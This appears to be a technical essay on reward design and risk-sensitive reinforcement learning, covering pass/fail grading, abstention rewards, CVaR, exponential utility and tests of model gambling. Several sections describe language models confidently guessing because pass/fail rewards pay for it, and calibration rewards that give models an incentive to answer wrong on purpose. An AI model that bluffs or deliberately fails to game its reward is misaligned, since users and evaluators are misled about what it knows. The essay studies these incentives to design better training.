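A slack move is not a fault if only the result matters and the program's estimates are accurate, but it is if someone needs the margin, such as a Go student using the program to find the best move. Even when only winning matters, a slack move can be a fault because extra points protect against misjudgment. AlphaGo had a delusion in about one game in five, so the difference between an estimated 99 and 98 percent chance of winning was too small to justify giving away many points.

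A desperate move is a fault if it lowers the program's chance of winning against the opponent it faces. To check, an engineer can have the program search the position again for much longer. If it then picks a different move, the first choice was probably a search error. If it still picks the desperate move, the engineer can play out both that move and the quiet alternative many times against a strong, independent opponent and compare the results. The desperate move is good play if it wins more often. If it wins less often, the program's model of its opponent is probably wrong, and changing the reward for points may only hide the mistake.

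## Training language models on pass/fail and relative scores

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text (pretraining), then usually apply reinforcement learning to improve its answers. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Under this scheme, a model that doesn't know an answer loses nothing by guessing, just as a Go program that is certain to lose risks nothing by playing a desperate move.

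### Why a blind guess beats "I don't know"

Let p be the model's chance of answering correctly. Under pass/fail grading, answering earns p on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is never worse than abstaining and is better whenever p is above zero. Even guessing a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 on average. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this for any beliefs a model has about which answers the grader will accept. They argue that pass/fail grading is one reason models keep hallucinating, or confidently stating plausible falsehoods.

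The model has an incentive to guess because its score can't fall below 0, as with the employee's bonus. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the user, "I don't know" is worth 0, and a wrong answer is worth −3. A blind guess among four options then averages −2 for the user but 0.25 for the model, which scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Pass/fail scores also influence which models developers release. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 20 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one guesses and the other abstains, the guesser gets 68 right and 32 wrong on average, and ranks above the other, which gets 60 right and none wrong. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know."

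*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

### Charging for wrong answers

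A penalty L for each wrong answer removes the free guess. Answering now beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p) × L > 0, which means p > L/(1 + L)

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

Thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 percent need penalties of 1, 3 and 9, respectively. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but the 2026 version corrects this to 3.) Scoring "I don't know" as t and a wrong answer as 0 creates the same incentive. For example, when t is 0.75, subtracting 0.75 from the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3.

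Many training runs fix the penalty at 1 and vary the reward for abstaining instead. Answering then gives an average reward of 2p − 1, so an abstention reward of 2t − 1 sets the threshold at t. *TIAR* (2026) cites this formula from earlier work.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, as some school exams do. They tested this, without any training, on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. When the question stated no scoring rule, the safeguard cut errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models (GPT-5's fell from 49 to 42 percent), so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score (GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30).

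The penalty made the safeguard worthwhile even when the question didn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18, but the models were still far too willing to answer. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by saying "I don't know" to every question.

### Training with a reward for abstaining

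In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models under two rewards, with the same training method. The pass/fail reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining. The three-way reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at a 50 percent chance of being correct. The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without looking anything up.

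| Model | Training reward | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (original model) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pass/fail | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None (original model) | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Pass/fail | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Three-way | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

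Pass/fail training almost eliminated abstention, as the theory predicts. Compared with the three-way reward, it gave Llama 5.7 more correct answers and 42.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions. That is an improvement only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 13 percent of the benefit from a right one. The three-way reward did reduce correct answers, especially on the hardest question set, where Llama's fell from 16.4 to 8.2 percent.

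The size of the abstention reward matters a lot, and the right size depends on the model. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on four-option medical exam questions with an added "I don't know" option. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong answers earned −1.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Granite 3.3 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
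|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

When abstaining earned −0.5, a blind guess among four options did equally well on average, and neither model abstained. When abstaining earned 0.3, Granite stopped answering entirely. It had answered 47 percent of the questions correctly before training, so answering everything would have earned about −0.06 per question. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones does better by always abstaining. Qwen, which started at 67.5 percent, learned to abstain selectively and got 82 percent of the questions it attempted right. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear.

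Training can reinforce abstention only if the model sometimes abstains. On a set of difficult math problems, the original Granite almost never said "I don't know," and this didn't change after reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25, with 66 percent right and 34 percent wrong. Jha and colleagues then taught it to abstain by showing it examples in which a random 30 percent of the answers were "I don't know." After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, this model abstained on 39 percent of the problems, got 35 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. For every 100 problems, it gave 31 fewer correct answers and only 8 fewer wrong ones, which is worse for most purposes.

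A reward with only two values does not have to encourage guessing. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives a response a reward of 1 if a checking program finds no conflict with documents from the web, and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" always earns 1. Because a model could maximize this reward by never answering anything, the training also penalizes it for drifting from its original behavior.

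With this reward, Qwen3 8B gave wrong answers to 27 percent of the factual questions in PopQA, down from 71 percent. It abstained on 55 percent, and its correct answers fell only from about 20 to 18 percent. When Chen and colleagues told it to guess anyway, it was as accurate as before, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. But when they made the drift penalty too weak, the model began to write very short, uninformative responses, which rarely contradict anything.

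### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also state how sure it is instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. The designer then sets one reward for a correct answer and another for a wrong one, both depending on the stated confidence c. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that some of these rewards give a model an incentive to get questions wrong on purpose.

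The quadratic score from the forecasting contests can reward deliberate failure. Without its constant, it gives −(1 − c)² for a correct answer with stated confidence c and −c² for a wrong one. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right averages −p(1 − p), while a model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence does better by scoring 0. Adding 1 for a correct answer raises the honest average to p², which increases with p, so the model should always give its best answer. If the designer doubles the weight of the quadratic part, the honest average becomes p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so deliberate failure again scores better on hard questions.

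Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with each reward on questions about supplied documents. They removed some of the documents to make the questions harder.

| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average when honest | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | p | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | p² | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | p(2p − 1) | 53.0% | 9.6% |
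| −(1 − c)² | −c² | −p(1 − p) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell most on the hard questions, as expected in theory. The reward in the second row is the penalty formula averaged over random thresholds. Suppose a computer draws a threshold t with probability density 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds are more likely, and enters the model's answer only if c is above t. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). The average reward is then 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that any such weighting of thresholds gives a reward with no incentive for deliberate errors.

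Their proof concerns what the model should do, but training can still fail to produce that behavior. On a set of difficult math problems, training with one reward that met all their conditions lowered accuracy on the easier questions from 53 to 33 percent.

### How much of the guessing comes from the reward

Models also make things up for reasons unrelated to pass/fail scores. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, Llama got 53 percent of the questions wrong before pass/fail training, which added 10 percentage points. The pass/fail reward in the experiment clearly didn't create most of the errors. The 53 percent doesn't measure the effect of pretraining alone, though, because Llama's developers had already given it other training.

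Kalai and colleagues agree that pretraining is a separate cause of errors. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. They estimate that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

In *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), Ravikumar describes research in which training models to reason made them more likely to call software tools they didn't have. The effect appeared even when the training used only school math problems, which fits the idea that a reward for always producing an answer teaches a general habit. However, it also appeared when changing the prompt made the model reason, with no extra training, so the reward can't be the whole explanation. Ravikumar concludes that changing benchmarks is necessary but not sufficient.

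*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) adds three other causes of error: gaps and mistakes in the training data, the trade-off between varied and accurate writing, and mathematical limits on what any program can compute. One of its proofs shows that a program that predicts whether other programs will ever stop running will be wrong infinitely often, but that program has to answer yes or no and can't abstain. Limits of this kind explain why a model can't know everything, but not why it bluffs when it could abstain. A reward can change that behavior.

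### Comparing answers to the same question

Most of these training experiments used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer receives the score

(reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If one answer in a group of four gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58.

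Subtracting a group's average score from each answer's score doesn't by itself reward spread, as the baseline proof showed earlier, even though it resembles a contest. A model choosing between a safe 10 and an even chance of 0 or 19 still learns to play safe, whereas ranking the answers leaves it with no preference. Training the model to imitate only the best answer in each group does reward spread. If the model writes four answers at a time and starts by gambling half the time, the best answer is a gamble 69 percent of the time. After the model has learned to imitate those answers, the figure rises to 83 percent in the next round.

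Dividing by the standard deviation complicates this in small groups, because each answer's reward affects the standard deviation itself. In a group of two, the better answer always scores 1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap between them, so GRPO uses only their ranking.

Relative scoring can override a carefully chosen abstention reward. Suppose a group has two answers, where one is "I don't know" and the other is right with probability p. If the abstention reward is between −1 and 1, abstaining gets a relative score of 1 when the other answer is wrong and −1 when it is right. Its average score is 1 − 2p, so abstaining does better on average only when p is below 50 percent, whatever threshold the designer intended. The distortion is smaller in larger groups.

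*KARL* (2026) describes a related problem. On hard questions, especially early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In a group of three wrong answers and one "I don't know," abstaining scores 1.73 after normalization, whether its reward is 0.3 or −0.9. The model therefore learns to abstain before it can learn the answers, and it may never recover. This could have contributed to Granite's sudden jump in abstention from 7 to 78 percent. A simple precaution is to subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation, as Tan and colleagues did.

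### Paying for the best of k attempts

Sometimes a taste for risk is exactly what the designer wants. A researcher looking for a formula that fits some data can try a thousand candidates and keep one, just as the client with ten designs builds only the best. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of k attempts averages

average + (a multiplier that grows with k) × standard deviation

The table compares two models. The steady model's answers average 70 with a standard deviation of 5, and the erratic model's answers average 64 with a standard deviation of 12.

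| Attempts (k) | Multiplier | Best attempt, steady model | Best attempt, erratic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 72.8 | 70.8 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 75.1 | 76.4 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 77.1 | 81.1 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 78.8 | 85.2 |

Rewarding the best of four or more attempts therefore favors the erratic model, although its typical answer is worse. On pass/fail tasks, using a variety of methods has a similar effect to having a wide spread of scores. Suppose one method solves 60 percent of problems and another solves only the remaining 40 percent. A model that always uses the better method succeeds 60 percent of the time, however often it tries. A model that picks a method at random succeeds 50 percent of the time with one attempt and 94 percent of the time with four.

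Petersen, Landajuela and colleagues (2021) built this goal into training in *Deep Symbolic Regression*, which searches for formulas that fit data. Their risk-seeking policy gradient maximizes the average of the top 5 percent of results instead of the average of all of them. At each step, the program reinforces only the top 5 percent of its attempts, each in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. This reward is a call option whose strike rises as the program improves. The steady model in the table averages 80.3 over its top 5 percent of results, and the erratic one averages 88.8. The method recovered more of the target formulas than an ordinary policy gradient did.

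More recent work applies the idea to language models by training them to maximize the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small increase in p raises it by k × (1 − p)^(k − 1) times as much. With eight attempts, this factor is 5.6 when p is 5 percent and 0.06 when p is 50 percent, so training concentrates on hard problems. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, report that this lets models make progress on difficult tasks where ordinary training stalls.

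When every attempt in a group gets the reward of the best one, bad answers receive the same credit as a good answer in their group, a problem *RSPO* (2025) calls hitchhiking. The remedy is to credit each answer only for what it adds to the group's best result, so a correct answer earns credit only when all the others fail.

These objectives are suitable only when the user will make k attempts, can recognize the best one, and loses nothing from the failures. Someone who asks the erratic model a single question gets an answer that is 6 points worse on average. Picking the best attempt also requires an accurate checker. If 1 percent of attempts are correct and an automatic test passes 2 percent of the wrong ones, only about a third of the answers that pass are correct. Making more attempts raises the chance of finding an answer that passes, but doesn't make that answer more likely to be correct.

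## Choosing a risk-sensitive training objective

Training on the best of several attempts favors behavior with more variable outcomes. More often, a designer wants to discourage variability, because a rare bad episode does more harm than the average suggests. Making the reward proportional to the outcome isn't enough, since that only makes training risk-neutral. A risk-sensitive objective keeps the same reward but trains the model to maximize something other than the average reward.

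Suppose policy A returns 11 in 95 percent of episodes and −9 in the rest, and policy B returns 4 or 14 with equal chance. The table shows each policy's score under the main alternatives to expected return. The parameter λ sets the penalty for variance, and c sets the risk aversion of the exponential utility.

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 10 | 9 | A |
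| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.1 | 8.1 | 6.5 | A |
| Exponential utility, c = 0.1 | 8.2 | 7.8 | A |
| Exponential utility, c = 0.2 | 4.5 | 6.8 | B |
| Average of the worst half | 9 | 4 | A |
| Average of the worst tenth | 1 | 4 | B |

A variance penalty favors policy A at any λ because A has a higher average and lower variance, even though only A can lose 9.

### What each objective measures

**Mean minus variance** scores a policy by

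E[R] − λ × Var(R)

where R is the return. A policy gradient method can maximize it by giving each episode the reward R − λ × (R − m)², where m is the current average return, held fixed during the update. This objective suits tasks in which variability is itself the cost, or in which returns roughly follow a bell curve. Its weakness, like the Sharpe ratio's, is that it penalizes good surprises as heavily as bad ones.

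**Exponential (or entropic) utility** scores a policy by its certainty equivalent:

−(1/c) × ln E[e^(−cR)]

When c is small, the certainty equivalent is close to the mean minus c/2 times the variance, as Maddison and colleagues note. The two are equal at any c if returns are normally distributed, but they differ when losses are rare and large. For policy A at c = 0.2, the variance formula gives 8.1, but the certainty equivalent is 4.5. As c grows, the certainty equivalent approaches the policy's worst possible return.

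Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, explain this caution as protection against a changed environment. The score is the lowest total an imaginary opponent could reach by changing the odds, where the total is the average return plus a penalty that grows as the new odds move away from the real ones. For policy A at c = 0.2, the opponent raises the chance of losing 9 from 5 percent to 74 percent. Noorani and colleagues tested this kind of training on a simulated cart that balances a pole. When they changed the pole's length after training, an ordinary learner's performance dropped sharply, while the risk-sensitive learner was less affected.

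The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) describes exponential utility as the most common risk measure in its field, but warns that it may not match a given user's preferences. The right c also depends on the reward's units, so a designer who switches from dollars to cents has to divide c by 100 to keep the same behavior.

**Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** is the average return over the worst share α of episodes. It suits a designer who can say which share of bad cases matters, and the answer is in the same units as the return. A training program can use an equivalent form:

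CVaR = the largest value, over all thresholds η, of η − (1/α) × E[max(0, η − R)]

For policy A with α = 0.1, the best threshold η is 11. The average shortfall below it is 0.05 × 20 = 1, and 11 − 1/0.1 = 1, as in the table. The best η is also the cutoff between the worst tenth of outcomes and the rest, so training can learn the cutoff and the policy together.

Limiting the average cost is a weaker safeguard than limiting the tail. *BCPPO* (2026) compares training methods on simulated control tasks, and 18 of its 175 final policies kept their average cost within the limit but had a cost CVaR above it. This gap appeared in a minority of combinations of method and task, so a designer should report both figures.

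**Distributional reinforcement learning** estimates the distribution of returns instead of only their average. One version learns a set of percentiles. To learn the 10th percentile, the program raises its estimate by 0.1 of a small step when a return lands above it and lowers it by 0.9 of a step when one lands below. These changes balance on average when 10 percent of returns fall below the estimate. In a long task, the program can update its estimate before the final return is known, using the next reward plus a percentile it has already estimated for the following situation.

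Learning the distribution of outcomes gives the designer information, but the designer must still choose a goal. A program that learns the distribution and then picks the action with the highest average is still risk-neutral. The method is useful when the designer hasn't yet decided how much caution to apply or wants to show the spread to an overseer. It needs enough percentiles. With only four, at 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5 percent, policy A appears to yield 11 every time.

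### When a learner abandons its own plan

Most reinforcement learning works backward from later situations to earlier ones. Once an algorithm has a value for each possible next situation, it can find the best current action without looking at the rest of the episode again. Some risk-sensitive objectives don't allow this.

Suppose a delivery robot breaks down on one trip in ten, and trips without a breakdown return 20. After a breakdown, the robot can make a slow repair, which gives the trip a return of 4, or a quick one, which gives it a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The robot's objective is its average return over the worst tenth of its trips.

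Before setting out, the robot should plan the quick repair. The worst tenth of trips are those with a breakdown, and the quick repair gives them an average of 5 instead of 4. But if the robot recalculates after breaking down, the worst tenth of the remaining outcomes averages 0 with the quick repair and 4 with the slow one. So it switches to the slow repair, which lowers its original objective from 5 to 4.

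An objective is dynamically consistent if a plan that is best at the start stays best along the way. CVaR of the whole return and mean minus λ times variance are both dynamically inconsistent. Suppose half of all episodes give a return of 10, and in the other half the learner can choose 10 or 14. With λ = 1, a plan to choose 10 has an objective value of 10, while a plan to choose 14 has a value of 12 − 4 = 8. The best plan at the start is therefore to choose 10, but a learner that reconsiders when offered 14 will take it.

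Exponential utility is consistent. Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss*, set out its step-by-step rule, in which the value V of a situation s depends only on the next reward r and the next situation s′:

V(s) = −(1/c) × ln E[e^(−c × (r + V(s′)))]

With c = 0.2, the robot values the quick repair at 2.8 and the slow one at 4. Calculated from the start of the trip, the plans score 13.1 and 14.0, so the slow repair is better at both points.

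There are two ways to make CVaR consistent. The first is to fix the threshold at the start and minimize the average shortfall below it. With a threshold of 20, the slow repair falls short by an average of 16 and the quick one by 15, so the robot keeps to its plan. The program must then track its running total, as it did when the reward was a curve of the whole return. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) uses this approach to learn CVaR with Q-learning, a standard method.

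The second way is to apply CVaR again at every step, averaging over the worst tenth of the next step's possibilities. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that only risk measures built up in this way are consistent over time. This can be extremely pessimistic. Suppose each of ten steps gives a reward of 10 with a 90 percent chance and nothing otherwise. The average total is 90, and the worst tenth of totals averages about 72. The step-by-step version gives 0, because the worst tenth of outcomes at each step is 0.

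### Keeping exponential utility stable

Exponential utility can be computed backward from the final step, but it is hard to train. The usual method calculates e^(−cV) for the program's value estimate and for its target, r + V(s′), and uses half the squared difference as the loss. This loss depends on the value's level as well as on how wrong the estimate is. With c = 1, an estimate that is too high by 1 produces a loss of 0.00007 when the estimate is 5 and about 32,500 when it is −5, so training almost ignores mistakes in good situations and overreacts to them in bad ones.

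The Itakura-Saito loss, which Udovichenko and colleagues credit to a 2022 paper on financial hedging, avoids this. Let δ be the estimate minus the target, V(s) − r − V(s′). The loss is

(1/c²) × E[e^(cδ) − cδ − 1]

The loss depends only on δ, so it is 0.72 in both situations above. Its slope is zero when E[e^(cδ)] = 1. Taking V(s) out of the average gives e^(cV(s)) × E[e^(−c(r + V(s′)))] = 1, and solving for V(s) gives the step-by-step rule, so minimizing the loss finds the right value. Overestimating by 1 gives a loss of 0.72, while underestimating by 1 gives only 0.37, which is the asymmetry a cautious learner needs.

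Udovichenko and colleagues tested the Itakura-Saito loss on a hedging problem, in which the program trades a share to offset an option it has sold. With c = 10, all five runs with the Itakura-Saito loss converged, while all five with the usual loss failed. The older softplus loss also converged, but it finds the correct value only when returns follow a bell curve, and it was less stable at high values of c.

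On a simulated warehouse task, with three runs per loss, the two alternatives performed about equally and the usual loss destabilized training. The new loss still grows exponentially when an estimate is far too high, and in the financial experiments the researchers also limited the size of each update.

### Too few bad episodes to learn from

The simplest way to train on CVaR is to run a batch of episodes, keep the fraction α with the lowest returns, and make the actions in those episodes less likely, with larger reductions for returns further below the cutoff. With α = 0.1, a batch of 1,000 episodes leaves 100 to learn from.

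Discarding the best episodes also prevents the program from learning from its successes. Suppose that early in training it reaches its goal in 5 percent of episodes and scores 0 in the others. The worst tenth of episodes all score 0 and the cutoff is also 0, so every update is zero. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) attributes the term "blindness to success" for this problem to earlier work by Greenberg and colleagues.

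Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Start with the whole batch and shrink it gradually to the worst share. Greenberg and colleagues introduced this schedule.
- Train on the cutoff as well as on the average below it. A program can work out the best cutoff backward using all the data, and the 2026 paper on quantile gradients reports that this makes learning much more efficient.
- Keep every episode. With η fixed, maximizing CVaR is the same as maximizing the average of the return capped at η, a concave payoff like that of the employee whose bonus stopped growing at 100. *Return Capping* (2025) reports consistently better results than methods that discard episodes.
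- Reuse each episode. If the running total is part of the situation, the program can replay one episode as if it had started from many different totals, as *Reward Redistribution* does.

None of these objectives can account for disasters that never occurred in training. If policy A has a 5 percent chance of losing 9 in each episode, a batch of 20 episodes has a 36 percent chance of containing no losses.

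### Why caution can't repair a pass/fail reward

Suppose an episode earns a single reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a policy succeeds with probability p. For any utility function u,

E[u(R)] = p × u(1) + (1 − p) × u(0)

= u(0) + p × [u(1) − u(0)]

If u is increasing, the bracket is positive, so a policy with a higher probability of success p always scores higher, however risk-averse u is.

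In the earlier choice between a certain 10 and an even chance of 0 or 19, the agent is rewarded only for reaching 15. Only the gamble can reach 15, so an agent maximizing even a very cautious utility of the reward will choose it. To discourage the gamble, the designer has to measure the yield itself and apply the utility to that. Exponential utility of the yield, with c = 0.1, values the gamble at 5.5 and the safe action at 10.

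The other objectives don't help either. The worst tenth of episodes averages 0 for any policy that fails at least 10 percent of the time, so CVaR is the same for an 85 percent success rate as for a 20 percent one. Mean minus variance isn't an increasing utility and can reverse the ranking, but in an unhelpful way. With λ = 2, a policy that succeeds 30 percent of the time scores −0.12, which is lower than the 0 scored by a policy that always fails.

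A third outcome, such as "I don't know," gives caution something to work with. Under Wei and colleagues' three-way reward (1, 0 or −1), exponential utility makes a language model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds

1/(1 + e^(−c))

With c = 1, the threshold rises from 50 to 73 percent. Caution also matters when an episode contains many pass/fail tests, because their total can then vary.

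### Seeking risk on purpose during training

A taste for risk can help a learner find better policies, even if the designer wants a risk-neutral one in the end. Maddison and colleagues describe a tiny task in which the policy is a single probability p and the expected return is

1.5p² − 2p + 1

The best choice is p = 0, which returns 1. But a learner that starts with p above two-thirds can improve by raising p, so it gets stuck at p = 1 with a return of 0.5. If the learner is risk-seeking enough, it moves to p = 0 from any starting point.

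Teams of learners have a similar problem. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) gives an example with two players who share one reward. If both choose action a, they earn 2. If both choose b, they earn 6. If they differ, they lose 10. If each starts by choosing a 90 percent of the time, player 1 averages 0.8 from a and −8.4 from b, and so settles on a. Player 2 does the same, and they never learn to earn 6 by both choosing b.

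A risk-seeking player scores each action by (1/λ) × ln E[e^(λR)]. With λ = 1, action a is worth 1.9 and action b is worth 3.7, because the 10 percent chance of earning 6 dominates the expectation. Player 1 switches to b, and player 2's best reply is then also b.

Sinha and colleagues gradually reduce λ to zero during training, so the final policy is risk-neutral. They also keep policy updates small. On a task in which two agents push boxes for 100 steps, the full method scored 2,352, while versions that left out risk-seeking, small updates or both scored at most 771. The full method scored slightly higher than the best existing planners on a 100-step rover task (253 against 250) and much lower on a 100-step task with hidden tigers (120 against 171). They chose the starting λ separately for each environment and reported the best of five starts, so a designer should expect some trial and error.

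O'Donoghue's exploration method, described earlier, adds a bonus to the reward for actions whose results are still uncertain. He also proves that regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with a perfect policy, grows at most roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks toward zero.

Training for caution can reduce exploration. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (Nass, Belousov and Peters, 2019) analyzes a simple test problem in which risk-averse updates always narrowed the range of behavior the learner tried, which can make it settle on a poor policy too early. Risk-seeking updates could widen the range, but sometimes moved away from the best answer. A designer who wants a cautious policy can therefore let the learner explore first and add caution later.

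Nass and colleagues also point out that relative entropy policy search, a standard robot-learning method, is risk-seeking by construction. It weights each attempt by e^(R/η), where η is here a temperature setting. With η = 5, the certain 10 gets a weight of 7.4 and the gamble of 0 or 19 gets 22.9 on average, so the method favors the gamble although it yields less on average. The weighting does no harm if the same choice always gives the same return, but when returns depend on luck, it reinforces lucky attempts.

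### Evidence from language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) changed the second step so that training gradually narrowed to the lowest-scoring responses in each batch.

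The experiments used GPT-2, a small and old model, which had to complete movie reviews positively. Existing classifiers scored the results. On the most negative prompts, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed sample of ordinary text, was 47.4 for the risk-averse version and 44.3 for ordinary RLHF, a small loss of fluency. The risk-averse version also produced less toxic text on two other tasks. On the larger GPT-J, the review score improved from −1.51 to −1.11, but this was a single run.

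These results reflect performance on hard prompts more than the chance of an unlucky response. The lowest-scoring responses in a batch come mostly from prompts that invite negative text, so the training is partly extra practice on those prompts. A model could improve on them and still occasionally give a terrible answer to an easy question.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the objective separately for each prompt, as the average reward over the worst share of its possible responses. Liu, Wu and colleagues compared models trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method on different shares. The main results are for Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters. Higher scores are better on every task.

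| Task | Scored on | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| Avoiding harm | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 |
| Positive reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Positive reviews | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |

On the reviews task, the cautious model did better in the tail and worse on the broader measure, which is the expected trade-off, although the scores varied a lot between runs. On the other two tasks, it did better on both measures. A pure trade-off between average and tail performance can't explain that, so concentrating on bad responses probably also made training more effective.

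Liu and colleagues' own method trains one model that takes the risk level as an input, so a user can change it without retraining. The model scored 8.54 on avoiding harm, measured on the worst 20 percent, compared with 8.58 for a model trained specifically for that level. An untrained model given the risk level in its prompt scored only 0.98.

The two studies provide reasonable evidence that training on the tail improves a small model's worst scores from an automatic grader, but much less evidence about how people would judge the responses. Liu and colleagues had a separate language model compare the answers, which makes it less likely that the models only learned to score well with one grader, but they acknowledge the need for human evaluation. Neither study gave a model a choice between a safe option and a gamble, so they don't show whether this training makes a model more careful with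 money, for example. The character training that Dhoot and colleagues used addresses that question more directly.

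## Testing whether a trained model gambles

A model that takes a losing bet may have a taste for risk, but it may also be responding correctly to its payoff or getting the arithmetic wrong. A tester can separate these explanations by offering the same gambles under several payoffs and comparing the model's choices with the best ones:

1. Check that the model understands the task. Ask it to restate the rules, track a score over several rounds and calculate an average payoff. If it can't, its choices say little about its attitude to risk.
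2. Offer choices with the same average and different spreads, and say that the reward is proportional to points. A certain 10, an even chance of 5 or 15, an even chance of 0 or 20, and a 10 percent chance of 100 all average 10, so a consistent favorite reveals an attitude to spread. Then vary the certain amount until the model switches, which gives its certainty equivalent.
3. Repeat the questions after telling the model that it is ahead or behind, choosing which at random.
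4. Repeat them with a threshold reward and with a prize for rank.
5. Compare the answers with the best policy for each payoff.

The table shows which option is best in the final choice between a certain 10 and an even chance of 0 or 19. The threshold reward requires a total of at least 30. The rank prize goes to whoever finishes with the higher total and is split if there is a tie. The rival will finish on 30.

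| Points so far | Proportional reward | Threshold reward | Prize for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Safe | No difference | No difference |
| 15 | Safe | Gamble | Gamble |
| 20 | Safe | Safe | No difference |
| 25 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 45 | Safe | No difference | No difference |

A model that gambles only where the table lists gambling as the better option is following the payoff, and an owner who dislikes the result should change the payoff. A model that also gambles under the proportional reward gives up half a point each time, which suggests it prefers risk. The "no difference" cells are also useful, because the payoff there gives no reason to prefer either option.

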